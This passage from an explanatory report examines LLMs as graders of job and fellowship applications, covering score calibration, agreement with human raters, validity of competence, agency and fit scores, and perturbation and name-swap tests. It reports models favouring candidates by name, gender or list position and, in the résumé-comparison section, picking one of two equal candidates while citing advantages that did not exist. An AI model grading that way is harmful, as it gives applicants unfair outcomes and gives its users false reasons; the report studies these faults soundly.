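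Changing the scale also changes individual scores. When Kim and colleagues went from 0–5 to 0–10, 5% of the scores for mathematics answers and 20% of the scores for following instructions moved by more than a tenth of the scale, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The charity should therefore keep one scale throughout a round. Converting old scores to a new scale by arithmetic is risky. A 7 on a scale from 1 to 10 is two thirds of the way up, which converts to about 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the model might have given a 3 or a 4.

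More available numbers don't create finer judgements, so the charity needs only as many levels as it can describe.

### Asking for a wider spread

In May 2026, a member of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, published automated profiles of the 30 users with the most karma (points from other users' votes). GPT-5.5 scored up to ten posts by each user on 41 dimensions, including humility, combativeness and rigour, mostly with whole numbers from 1 to 10. The profiles show each person's average scores.

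To prevent bunching, the prompt states that a rubric on which every dimension averages 5 is useless and instructs the model to "prefer extreme scores when signal is clear". It also describes what deserves a high or low score on some dimensions. Unlike the request for extreme scores, these descriptions can add information by telling the model what to look for.

Suppose two authors average 5.8 and 6.2 for rigour, with a typical error of 0.3 in each average. If the request only triples every score's distance from 6, the averages become 5.4 and 6.6, and the typical error grows to 0.9. The gap between the authors is wider, but it is just as uncertain relative to its size.

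The profiles also have an optional view that compares each author with the other 29. For every dimension, it subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives all 41 dimensions the same spread. If the authors barely differ in humility, this view makes their small differences, including random ones, look as large as the differences in any other dimension.

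Demanding extreme scores could still help if the model could make distinctions that didn't appear in its usual scores. Human ratings of some of the posts would show whether it helped, but the project had none. Its maker calls it a quick prototype and says only that the results looked roughly right at a glance. That impression is hard to interpret because the prompt included each author's name and the post's vote total. The prompt also included an instruction not to let the name affect the scores, but a profile could still partly reflect the author's reputation. The software also cut posts off after 6,000 characters.

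In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton ran a similar test with and without an instruction to be "extremely harsh, but fair". The model GPT-OSS rated 400 explanations from each of four models, including itself, on a five-point scale. For coherence, the gap between the best and worst average grew from 0.05 to 0.87 points, mostly because GPT-OSS's average rating of its own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63. An editor's note says the harsh prompt brought out flaws that the model had glossed over. But no person rated the explanations, so the larger gap could equally reflect a quirk in how GPT-OSS responds to that prompt.

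### Correcting scores against a human-scored sample

An organisation can leave the grader unchanged and convert its scores to a human scale afterwards. People score a sample of texts that the grader has also scored, and the organisation uses both sets of scores to work out the conversion formula.

The simplest correction is to subtract the average difference between an LLM's scores and human scores. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, lenient LLM graders scored solutions 6 to 18 points higher than the human reviewers' average. Subtracting each grader's average excess largely restored the pass rates at a fixed mark of 50 points. The human standard was also imprecise, since different reviewers' marks for the same solution spanned 24 points on average.

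Subtraction doesn't correct a difference in spread. Suppose the charity's staff score last year's forty statements for competence. The grader's scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the staff's have a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8, and the two sets correlate at 0.5. The last three rows of the table show different ways to translate the grader's score.

| Grader's score | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
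|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of statements | 5 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Average staff score | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Matching average and spread | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Best-fitting straight line | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Monotone mapping | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The first two translations are linear:

corrected score = 5.5 + slope × (grader's score − 7)

A slope of 1.5, the ratio of the standard deviations (1.8 ÷ 1.2), matches the staff's spread. Multiplying that ratio by the correlation gives a slope of about 0.75, which predicts the staff's scores with the smallest squared error. This slope is lower because a high score is partly luck.

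In a monotone mapping, the steps can differ in size, but a higher score from the grader never becomes a lower corrected score. Here the staff preferred the statements with a 7 to those with an 8. Isotonic regression, the usual way to fit such a mapping, merges the two groups and gives all 21 statements their joint average of 6.0.

The choice of mapping can decide whether someone passes a cut-off. If the charity requires a 6 on the staff's scale, the fellowship applicant's 7 passes with the monotone mapping but fails with either line. Matching the spread suits a charity that wants the corrected scores as a group to resemble its staff's, while the best-fitting line suits one that wants the best guess about each person.

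Quantile matching, another monotone method, matches scores by percentile. The grader gave 65% of the statements a 7 or less, so a 7 becomes the staff score at the 65th percentile. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 correction methods on texts that people had rated on a five-point scale. Quantile matching did best overall, cutting the typical error by 31%, to 0.53 points. The typical rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. A rising line can't change anyone's place in the ranking, and other monotone mappings can at most create ties.

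A useful sample can be fairly small:

- Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, matched the average and spread of models' scores for recorded conversations to human ones. The remaining distance between the two distributions was 0.70 without correction, 0.64 with eight randomly chosen conversations, 0.51 with 32 and 0.45 with 128.
- Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a linear correction stops improving after about 30 to 50 examples, while a flexible curve needs roughly ten times as many. This test used a simulated grader and GPT-4's scores in place of human ones.
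- *LLM Judges as Raters* found that 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that correction could remove.

Forty statements are therefore enough to fit a straight-line correction, provided the charity picks them at random, not just the strongest. Each attribute needs its own correction, and so does each combination of model and prompt. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, changing the model version shifted average scores by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

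The twelve models in the same audit differed in severity by up to 219 points, although all of them correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. In the worst case, correction cut the share of wrongful fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%, but differences between the models on particular essays remained.

No mapping can remove those disagreements, because its only input is the grader's score. The charity's twelve statements that the grader scored 7 all get the same corrected score, even if the staff gave one of them a 4 and another a 9. With a correlation of 0.5, the staff's scores typically lie about 1.6 points from the best-fitting line. The fellowship applicant's 7 therefore corresponds to a staff score of about 5.5, give or take 3 points.

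Stretching a model's scores to match the spread of reviewers' scores can hide how weakly the two are correlated. In one of the funding calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, matching the spread would multiply the differences between the best model's scores by 2.8. But the model's average rank correlation with the reviewers' average scores was only 0.26. If the ordinary correlation was similar, the best linear prediction of the reviewers' scores would multiply the differences by only about 0.7.

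Morandi suggests treating a slope below about 0.3 as a sign that no correction will make a grader's scores usable. This proposal would pass with its slope of 0.7, because tightly bunched scores raise the slope even when the correlation is weak. The charity should therefore check the correlation too. If it is low, the scores don't contain the distinctions the charity needs, and it will need a better prompt, more evidence about the applicants or a human reader.

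## Whether the score measures competence, agency or fit

Converting the fellowship applicant's 7 to the staff's scale doesn't show that the 7 measures competence. The model scored three attributes because the charity's prompt named them, and it would also have scored charisma if asked. The charity has to define each attribute before it can test whether the score measures it.

### What the three words mean

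Competence is always specific to a task or role. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a 2024 study by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues from the interview software company HireVue, defines competencies as clusters of knowledge, skills, abilities and other attributes that people apply at work and that contribute to an organisation's success. It notes that a customer service agent and a chief executive may both need problem solving, but at different levels. For the fellowship, competence might mean the ability to build software that a food bank can run without its author. The applicant says in her statement that she automated a rota, which is some evidence of this ability, but she doesn't say how well the program works or whether anyone still uses it.

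Some scales don't specify what a person should be good at. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had LLMs score "applicant competence" for Swedish medical fellowships on a scale from "missing" through "good" to "outstandingly good". With only these descriptions, each reviewer or model has to decide what the applicant should be good at.

Agency, the habit of starting things unprompted, can mean a disposition (what someone would tend to do across many situations) or a record (what she did in the situations she happened to be in). The fellowship applicant got her chance when a coordinator left. An equally enterprising applicant might have nothing comparable to report if she worked at a supermarket chain where only head office may change the rota, or if she spent her evenings caring for a parent.

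An applicant's statement contains only a record of what they did, and inferring their disposition from it requires knowing how much freedom they had to act. The anchored prompt that gives a 7 or 8 for starting something that other people now use scores the record. This is defensible as long as the charity doesn't read a 2 as a lack of drive. The charity could also ask every applicant what they were free to change and what they did about it.

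Fit depends on both the person and the place, so it can change even when the person doesn't. The applicant may thrive in a fellowship that sends her alone to a small shelter and be miserable in one that puts her in a team of engineers. A model can estimate fit only if the prompt describes the place. In the 2024 paper *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate interviews for a management traineeship. When they left the job advertisement out of the prompt, the models gave even more candidates high scores.

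A fit score can also change even if the person and the place stay the same. In *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)* (Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan, 2026), an LLM rewrote the résumés of 72 students, each for a particular job. Three other small models then mostly rated the students a better fit for those jobs than before. The rewriting may have brought out relevant experience, or only made the wording closer to the job advertisement's.

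### How much 300 words can show

Very short texts seem to contain little a model can use. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave GPT-4o Mini interview transcripts of different lengths and compared its personality ratings with the speakers' own questionnaire answers. With 100 tokens, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens, the highest was about 0.22, and whole transcripts did no better. A 300-word statement is about 400 tokens, which is closer to 100 than to 1,000.

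The content of the text may matter as much as its length. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, 2026) found that writing prompts aimed at a particular trait produced more valid scores than generic ones, because people's answers contained more information about that trait. HireVue asks a separate question for nearly every competency, and the average answer lasts about 1 minute 45 seconds, or about 260 words at an ordinary pace, so it has almost as much text for one competency as the charity has for all three attributes together. Replacing the open statement with one question per attribute would probably improve the charity's scores more than further work on the scoring prompt.

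### Agreement with a human rater

The most common test of an LLM grader is whether it agrees with people. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that accept correction from people, ran this test in its first grant round in 2026. The fund's sole manager read more than 100 applications and judged about 75% of them not promising, 15% promising and 10% very promising. Claude then judged 93 of the applications itself, using the manager's written criteria.

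The two verdicts were the same for 73% of the applications. That sounds respectable, but answering "not promising" every time would have matched the manager more often, as the manager pointed out. The fund's rounded percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Manager's verdict | Claude: very promising | Claude: promising | Claude: not promising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very promising | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
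| Promising | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Not promising | 0 | 9 | 61 | 70 |
| Total | 5 | 17 | 71 | 93 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If Claude had assigned its 5, 17 and 71 verdicts at random, it would have matched the manager on (9 × 5 + 14 × 17 + 70 × 71) ÷ 93², or 61%, of the applications. Kappa is therefore (0.73 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 0.3. For a grader that always answers "not promising", observed and chance agreement are both 75%, so its kappa is 0. Claude's verdicts therefore gave some information about the manager's, even though its raw agreement was lower, at 73%.

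This kappa treats every disagreement alike, although Claude and the manager never differed by more than one step. With half credit for one-step differences, kappa is about 0.47. A few disagreements can also lower kappa sharply when most cases belong in one category.

For a funder, the cell with the 10 matters more than the row and column totals. If Claude had screened the applications alone, it would have rejected ten of the 23 that the manager at first thought worth considering. On a second look, the manager agreed with Claude on about eight of those ten. Claude may have noticed weaknesses that the manager had missed, but the manager was reading Claude's arguments at the time, so the change of mind isn't independent evidence that Claude was right. The first verdicts weren't fully independent either, because Claude could see the manager's email replies to applicants, which sometimes showed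 what the manager thought.

Claude and the manager also valued different things. Claude was often impressed when it could run an applicant's code and confirm that it passed as many tests as the application claimed. The manager worried about other kinds of deception, such as applicants who feigned an understanding of the field. A table of verdicts won't show whether two raters who agree on most applications are judging the same qualities.

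### How inconsistent raters limit agreement

Even a perfect grader can't agree closely with people whose own ratings are full of random error. Testing specialists call this weakening of a correlation attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the grader × reliability of the raters)

In the calibration example, the grader's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the charity's staff. If the grader's reliability is 0.70 and the staff's is 0.50, their scores would correlate at only √(0.70 × 0.50), or about 0.59, even if both measured exactly the same quality. Without random error, the observed correlation of 0.5 would rise to 0.5 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.85. This correction doesn't make the fellowship applicant's 7 any more accurate, because the charity has to decide with scores that still contain the error.

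The same limit applies to the British grant reviewers in the study by Thelwall and colleagues. If their average correlation with one another, 0.24, is the reliability of one reviewer, a perfect measure of their shared judgement would correlate at √0.24, or 0.49, with any one of them. The best model's correlation of 0.19 therefore implies a correlation with that shared judgement of about 0.19 ÷ 0.49, or 0.39, compared with 0.49 for a single reviewer. On this estimate the model is a somewhat worse measure of it than one reviewer, which fits Thelwall and colleagues' suggestion that the model might replace one reviewer in the first stage.

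Comparing the model with members of the funding panels is a harder test. The panel members' scores correlated at 0.38 with one another but at only 0.14 with the model's. The same calculation gives 0.62 for a panel member and 0.23 for the model. Some of the panel members' agreement came from reading the same reviews before scoring, so 0.62 is too high for independent judgement. The model also saw only two sections of each application, and Thelwall and colleagues expect that this lowered its correlations.

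Someone who used the model's scores to choose between two proposals would pick the one reviewers rated higher on average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other kinds of application may be easier to score. Thelwall and colleagues cite an earlier study of requests to use physics equipment, in which correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and the tool.

The Swedish study is closer to the charity's case, because the council was choosing fellows and scored their competence. Sandström and Thelwall used 142 applications from 1994, and six medium-sized models scored each one five times. The models' overall scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores, and the highest was 0.33. When two expert panels scored the same application, their scores had a correlation of 0.62, but this comes from only 26 applications, so the true figure could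 be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

The models did about as well with the title and summary as with the full proposal. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns instead of evaluating the research. The models could do little but guess at applicant competence, since the researchers had removed personal information and given them only the research plan. The Swedish reviewers also judged applicants' earlier achievements, and may have known some of the applicants.

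A 1997 analysis of the same fellowship round found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores from those reviewers. A model that matched the reviewers better might have done so partly by copying that bias.

### Agreement with personality questionnaires

Good prose can sway staff too, so the charity also needs evidence from outside the text. Research on personality supplies some, because psychologists have well-tested personality questionnaires. Most studies use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Liff and colleagues suggest that conscientiousness, which includes being organised and goal-directed, may partly underlie initiative, though none of the five traits is the same as competence, agency or fit.

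In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues compared both kinds of evidence using mock interviews with 685 people. Four interview questions concerned extraversion and four concerned conscientiousness. Trained observers rated the recordings, and the participants filled in a questionnaire. The researchers reported R², the share of the variance in these ratings that a model's scores explain.

| GPT-4's R² | Observers' ratings | Participants' questionnaires |
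|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.11 | below 0 |

GPT-4's ratings agreed more closely with the observers' ratings than with the participants' self-ratings. Like the model, the observers had only the interview, while people rating themselves draw on their whole lives. Agreement with raters who saw the same material therefore tends to overstate how much a model has learned about the person.

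More precise instructions improved the conscientiousness ratings. When GPT-4 had no information about which trait a question concerned, its R² against the observers was about zero. Telling it which questions concerned conscientiousness raised this to 0.11. When the researchers named the narrower quality behind each question, such as diligence or organisation, and averaged GPT-4's ratings of these qualities, R² rose to about 0.40. For extraversion, GPT-4 did best with no such guidance.

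Recruiters in the study also rated how well each person would do in the job. GPT-4's scores for this were steady, with a correlation of 0.83 between two runs on the same interview and 0.85 when 145 participants repeated the interview at least seven months later. Yet its R² against the recruiters' ratings was below zero, worse than giving everyone the average rating. R² falls when scores are too high overall as well as when people are ranked wrongly, so this doesn't by itself prove that the ranking was bad. But in simulations of filling fewer than ten places, the models picked less than 10% of the people the recruiters would have chosen.

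Some models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still gave consistent scores that correlated only weakly with questionnaire results. In a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, three models rated 518 people on the Big Five from interviews about their lives and recent stresses. The interviewees included firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis and students. The highest correlation with the questionnaires was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and kappa was below 0.10 throughout. In a repeatability test with GPT-4o Mini, the intraclass correlation across three runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, with conscientiousness at 1.00.

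*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used the same interviews. Prompting GPT-5 mini again gave weak results. Fine-tuning another model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 80% of the interviews and testing it on the rest gave correlations of up to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness.

This suggests that the transcripts contain more information about personality than the prompted models used. But some of that information may be about groups rather than individuals. The interviews came from five separate studies with different questions, so a fine-tuned model could learn, for example, that firefighters tend to score higher on a trait, and then recognise a firefighter from the topic. Testing the model on a group absent from the training data would show how much of the 0.72 remains.

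*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour*) provides the strongest evidence in favour of prompted models. Seven commercial models rated people's Big Five traits from spontaneous streams of thought in one sample and daily video diaries in another. Their ratings agreed with questionnaire scores at least about as well as established benchmarks did, including trained models and ratings by people who knew the participants. The average of all seven models' ratings agreed best. The ratings also predicted daily behaviour and mental health, which makes it unlikely that they merely reflected writing style.

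Several differences could explain why Wright and colleagues got better results. Zhu and colleagues used a questionnaire with only ten questions, two per trait. Such a short measure is less reliable, which lowers every correlation with it. Their interviewers asked about particular events, whereas a stream of thought can reveal what someone dwells on when nobody has set the topic. Averaging seven models will have helped too.

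These findings are hard to carry over to applications, because applicants have more reason to present themselves as organised and calm than people recording a diary for researchers. Résumés, which people write to impress, gave much worse results. Koizumi and colleagues asked three models whether each student was high or low on each of the Big Five, compared with the median student. The models were right between 44% and 63% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, called all 72 students highly conscientious, which was correct for 53% of them and gave a kappa of exactly 0. The models were small and a résumé offers few clues to personality, so the study is better evidence about small models reading résumés than about current LLMs in general.

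Asking people questions seems to work better than reading whatever they have written. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people each had 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four on each of five personality traits. The model could ask follow-up questions when an answer was vague. Ratings from a separate scoring prompt correlated with a 50-question personality test, with correlations ranging from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people the estimates are rough, and the 0.42 for conscientiousness is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.7. Still, a charity that wants to know about agency could reasonably try a few follow-up questions.

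### Whether the three scores differ from one another

The charity's competence and agency scores could both agree fairly well with other evidence and still measure the same thing. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check for this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which requires measuring at least two attributes by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

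In this invented example, the charity measures competence and agency with its LLM grader, and its staff also rate the applicants after a day of trial work. The figures in italics are reliabilities.

| | LLM: competence | LLM: agency | Staff: competence | Staff: agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM: competence | *0.80* | | | |
| LLM: agency | 0.75 | *0.80* | | |
| Staff: competence | 0.40 | 0.35 | *0.70* | |
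| Staff: agency | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | *0.70* |

The LLM's scores correlate with the staff's at 0.40 for both competence and agency. This is evidence of convergent validity, which is agreement between different methods measuring the same attribute. The other requirement is discriminant validity: measures of different attributes should agree less. Here the LLM's competence scores correlate at 0.35 with the staff's agency ratings, almost as highly as with the staff's competence ratings, and at 0.75 with the LLM's own agency scores.

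After correction for attenuation, the correlation between the LLM's two scores is 0.75 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.94, so they contain nearly the same information. The fellowship applicant's 7 and 8 therefore tell the charity little more than a single rating would. For the staff, the corrected correlation is 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.71, which suggests that they see two related but different qualities.

Part of such an overlap may be real, because competent people may also start more things. Another part may be halo, the tendency to rate different attributes according to one general impression. A fluent statement could raise the scores for competence, agency and fit together. The two explanations are hard to separate with a single method, since both produce high correlations. Comparing the LLM's ratings with the staff's helps, though the staff's ratings can also contain halo.

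If an LLM grader returns all three scores in one reply, there is an additional source of halo effect. The competence score can influence the agency score because it is already part of the text the model is continuing. Requesting each score in a separate call removes this influence, but the same polished statement can still raise all three scores.

HireVue took similar care with its human raters. The raters scored one competency at a time, and Liff and colleagues drew the answers for each competency from different interviews so that a good impression from one answer wouldn't carry over to another. Liff and colleagues then trained a separate scoring model for each of 15 competencies, such as composure, team orientation and problem solving. The study is unusually large and shows how hard it is to keep such scores distinct, though these models are not LLM graders. Four of its five authors worked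 for HireVue, which sells the product.

The models' scores correlated at 0.66 on average with human ratings of the same competency. That is a good result, because the human ratings had a reliability of 0.66, which limits the correlation to √0.66, or about 0.81. But the models' scores for different competencies also correlated with one another, at 0.58. When applicants took another interview about six weeks later, their two scores for the same competency correlated at 0.72. An applicant's problem-solving score therefore predicted her next problem-solving score only somewhat better than it predicted her other scores on the same day.

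For 13 of the 15 competencies, the score correlated significantly more strongly with human ratings of the same competency than it did, on average, with the other scores. Communication did worst, with an average correlation of 0.74 with the other competencies. HireVue scores it on every answer, so some of that overlap comes from the design. Liff and colleagues add that the competencies overlap by definition, since considering other people's needs matters for both customer service and developing colleagues. They also think the interview method probably makes the scores more correlated.

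The figures 0.66 and 0.58 are only partly comparable, because the first compares machine scores with human ratings, while the second compares machine scores with other machine scores in a different group of applicants. A full matrix would also include correlations such as the one between human ratings of composure and machine scores for problem solving in the same people.

General-purpose LLMs may distinguish between competencies better than trained models do. In the dissertation *A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, Couvillion (2025) trained scoring models on 636 employees and tested them on 103 others, who were part-time business students in China. Scores from prompted LLMs had better convergent and discriminant validity than those from the trained models. The test favoured the LLMs because they needed no training data, while the trained models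 had to transfer to a new group, but most organisations are in the same situation.

Few studies measure halo in LLM graders directly, but there is a hint of it in the conversations that Matšenas and colleagues analysed. When they grouped the scores by similarity, four of the five traits from the conversations paired with the same trait from the questionnaire, but conscientiousness from the conversations was grouped with extraversion. Talkative people may have come across as well organised, but with 33 participants this could easily be chance.

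In the résumé study, gpt-oss-20B labelled 69 of the 72 students highly open, all 72 highly conscientious, 68 highly agreeable and none neurotic. This resembles halo, but it is leniency, since the model rated almost everyone favourably. Halo concerns differences between people, and these ratings left almost no differences to correlate. A charity could miss leniency if it checked only the correlations between its columns, or halo if it checked only the averages.

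The charity can test its own scores with last year's forty statements. If competence and agency correlate at 0.75, the true figure probably lies between about 0.6 and 0.9, which is enough to show that the two scores overlap heavily. The charity should then look for applicants whom its staff consider capable but passive, or full of initiative but unskilled, and check whether the LLM gives them different scores for the two attributes. If there are no such applicants, the charity has little reason to ask for both scores.

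To test whether the score measures fit, the charity can use the same statements to score the same forty people for an unrelated fellowship, such as one for concert pianists. Nearly all the scores should fall, and the order should change. If the software builders with the best statements still rank highest, with an 8 or a 9, the "fit" column contains a general opinion of the applicants.

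## Which changes in the text should move the score

The charity can test its scores without knowing anyone's true competence. It takes an old statement, changes one thing in it and has the model score both versions. An attribute's score should move in the right direction if the change is relevant to that attribute, and stay the same otherwise.

The charity should write down what it expects before it sees any scores. For the fellowship applicant, the list might look like this:

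| Change to her statement | Competence | Agency | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director asked her to rebuild the rota | Same | Lower | Same |
| A friend had to rewrite her program because it kept failing | Lower | Same | Same |
| The rota was for a golf club, and she wants to help other golf clubs | Same | Same | Lower |
| She has a different first name | Same | Same | Same |
| An extra paragraph repeats what she has already said | Same | Same | Same |

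The golf club also provides a check for halo, because her competence score shouldn't fall along with fit.

Because scores vary between runs, the charity needs to score each version several times. With a standard error of 0.66 for one run, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.3, so chance could explain a gap of up to 0.6 points. Scoring six versions of each of ten old statements, with ten runs per version, takes 600 calls and would cost about $12 at the price Purdue paid.

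The charity made one version better or worse than the other, so nobody has to know how competent the applicant is. Castleman and colleagues chose this approach because people who rate applicants also make mistakes and have biases, so a model can agree with them and still be wrong.

A grader has to respond to relevant changes in the text and ignore irrelevant ones. If it always answers 7, its score rightly stays the same when a first name changes, but it also stays the same when a program kept failing. A grader that counted words would give a higher score for a new achievement, but also for a paragraph that repeats an old one.

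A grader can pass the test and still give scores that are two points too high, because the test checks only the direction of a change. The test also can't settle most real choices between applicants, where each has something the other lacks.

### Adding and removing qualifications

Castleman and colleagues ran the test with 186 job descriptions. They had LLMs write résumés that met exactly the required qualifications, then made better versions by adding one to three of the employer's preferred qualifications and worse versions by removing one to three required ones. To make equally qualified pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two copies different signals of race or gender.

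Nine models then compared the résumés in pairs and could either pick one or abstain. If R(a) is the set of relevant qualifications that candidate a has, the correct answers follow from two rules:

- If R(a) contains everything in R(b) and something more, prefer a.
- If R(a) = R(b), treat a and b as equal.

Castleman and colleagues call success on the unequal pairs "criterion validity" and success on the equal pairs "discriminant validity". Both terms usually mean something else in testing, where criterion validity concerns later outcomes. These are some of the results for software engineering jobs:

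| Model | Picked the better résumé | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, detected relevant changes almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4, but it also picked a winner in 63% of the pairs where the candidates were equally qualified. Llama 3.3 70B rarely picked a winner between equal candidates, but it missed more than a quarter of the real differences. When models picked one of two equal candidates, they sometimes wrote that the two were equally qualified and then cited an advantage that didn't exist, such as better formatting.

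Small differences were the hardest to detect. Across all jobs, when the résumés differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 picked the better one 98% to 99% of the time, depending on which LLM had written them. When they differed by one, GPT-5 was right 83% to 90% of the time and GPT-4o mini 50% to 59%. For most models, nearly all errors were abstentions. In a system that gives whole-number scores, the equivalent error would be a false tie, such as a 7 for both applicants.

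The models also did slightly worse when the changed qualification was a soft skill, such as curiosity, than when it was an educational credential (81% against 85%), so they may also be less reliable at scoring agency. On real résumés from Reddit, their success rate on unequal pairs was 9 percentage points lower on average. Prompt wording mattered less. Castleman and colleagues report that results typically varied by about 4% between their three wordings.

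Models can overlook far more in a long document. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, took six real proposals to a British research funder and weakened them in 42 ways. To make the team less competent, for example, they removed or replaced key people or cut evidence of technical skills. GPT-OSS-20B reviewed the weakened proposals, and three other models judged whether each review had criticised the weakness introduced or an obvious consequence of it.

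The reviews caught 21% of the changes overall. With half credit for partial detections, the rates for the six kinds of damage were:

| What the researchers weakened | Detected |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the funding call | 41% |
| Funding | 33% |
| Timeline | 21% |
| Impact | 15% |
| Team competency | 10% |
| Clarity | 6% |

A model's competence scores deserve little trust if it fails to mention nine out of ten changes to a team's competency. But a review can leave out a fault that lowered the score, and the study has no comparable detection rate for human reviewers. The scores were too erratic to help much. When the model read the whole proposal at once, only about 14% of the variance in its scores reflected real differences between proposals.

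Reviewing a few sections at a time raised that share to 50% and the average detection rate from 17% to 29%. The prompts for whole proposals often exceeded 30,000 tokens, while the charity's applicants write about 400, so its grader has less text in which to miss something. Thorne and colleagues attribute the poor result on clarity to the models filling gaps from context. For instance, when an acronym's explanation was removed, the reviews never mentioned it.

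### Names, gender and order

A first name is the standard example of an irrelevant detail. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs for jobs in 70 occupations. Each pair appeared twice, with the man's and woman's names swapped the second time, so any difference in quality between the CVs cancelled out. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. Order had a larger effect. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time.

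When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, the preference for women nearly vanished. The average gap was 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model's gap was statistically significant. The CVs in each pair were about equally good, so a slight preference could decide the outcome when a model had to choose between them. Separate scoring therefore protects applicants better than direct comparison, although a tiny gap can still get an applicant rejected if the cut-off is strict.

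Castleman and colleagues also found that most models picked white men least often when forced to choose between equally qualified candidates, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. When models could abstain and the résumés stated race and gender explicitly, they wrongly preferred white men in 14% of equal pairs and other groups in 24% on average. One of the explicit signals was an award from a professional association for the candidate's group. An association for white men would be unusual, which may explain part of the gap.

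Other results differ in direction. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) had five models score real résumés before and after adding names or activities associated with a racial group. GPT-4o scored the Asian versions 0.29 points above the originals, while Llama 3.3 70B scored them 0.36 below. But Llama also scored the white versions 0.30 below the originals, so most of its drop came from the editing rather than the group. GPT-4o scored the Asian versions 0.24 points above the white ones, while Llama scored them only 0.06 below.

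The largest deviations from the original scores were for cultural fit, where GPT-4o rated the Asian versions 0.80 higher and Llama rated them 0.50 lower. Vague attributes probably leave more room for such effects, which is another reason to define fit in the prompt.

Wen and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually ranked men above women, whereas in Rozado's study it favoured women. Rozado's result is the stronger evidence, because Rozado swapped the names between the same two CVs. Wen and colleagues built the competing versions from different people's CVs, so differences between the CVs may explain part of their result.

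An experiment by the freelance marketplace Malt compares the effects of relevant and irrelevant signals on the same scale. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2025) combined different skills, prices, names and other details into 10,800 freelancer profiles and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the probability of hiring for all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale.

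| Change to a well-matched profile | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.19 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.69 |
| Wants remote work, but the project is on site | −0.50 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name instead of a European man's | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name instead of a European man's | +0.001 |

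On average, the model passed on both counts, but the effect of a name depended on the rest of the profile. An Arabic name lowered a perfectly matched freelancer's score by 0.026 points. It raised the score of someone with too little experience by about 0.045 points, because the model penalised the lack of experience less. It lowered the score of someone with no reputation by about 0.094 points, because the model penalised the lack of reputation more. These effects almost cancel in the average.

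The effects Hoffmann and colleagues report are less than a tenth of a point and come from a single model. However they might be treated under discrimination law, they are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. Name-swap tests should include weak statements as well as strong ones, since a test on strong statements alone could miss an effect or even show it in the wrong direction.

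### Text written by language models

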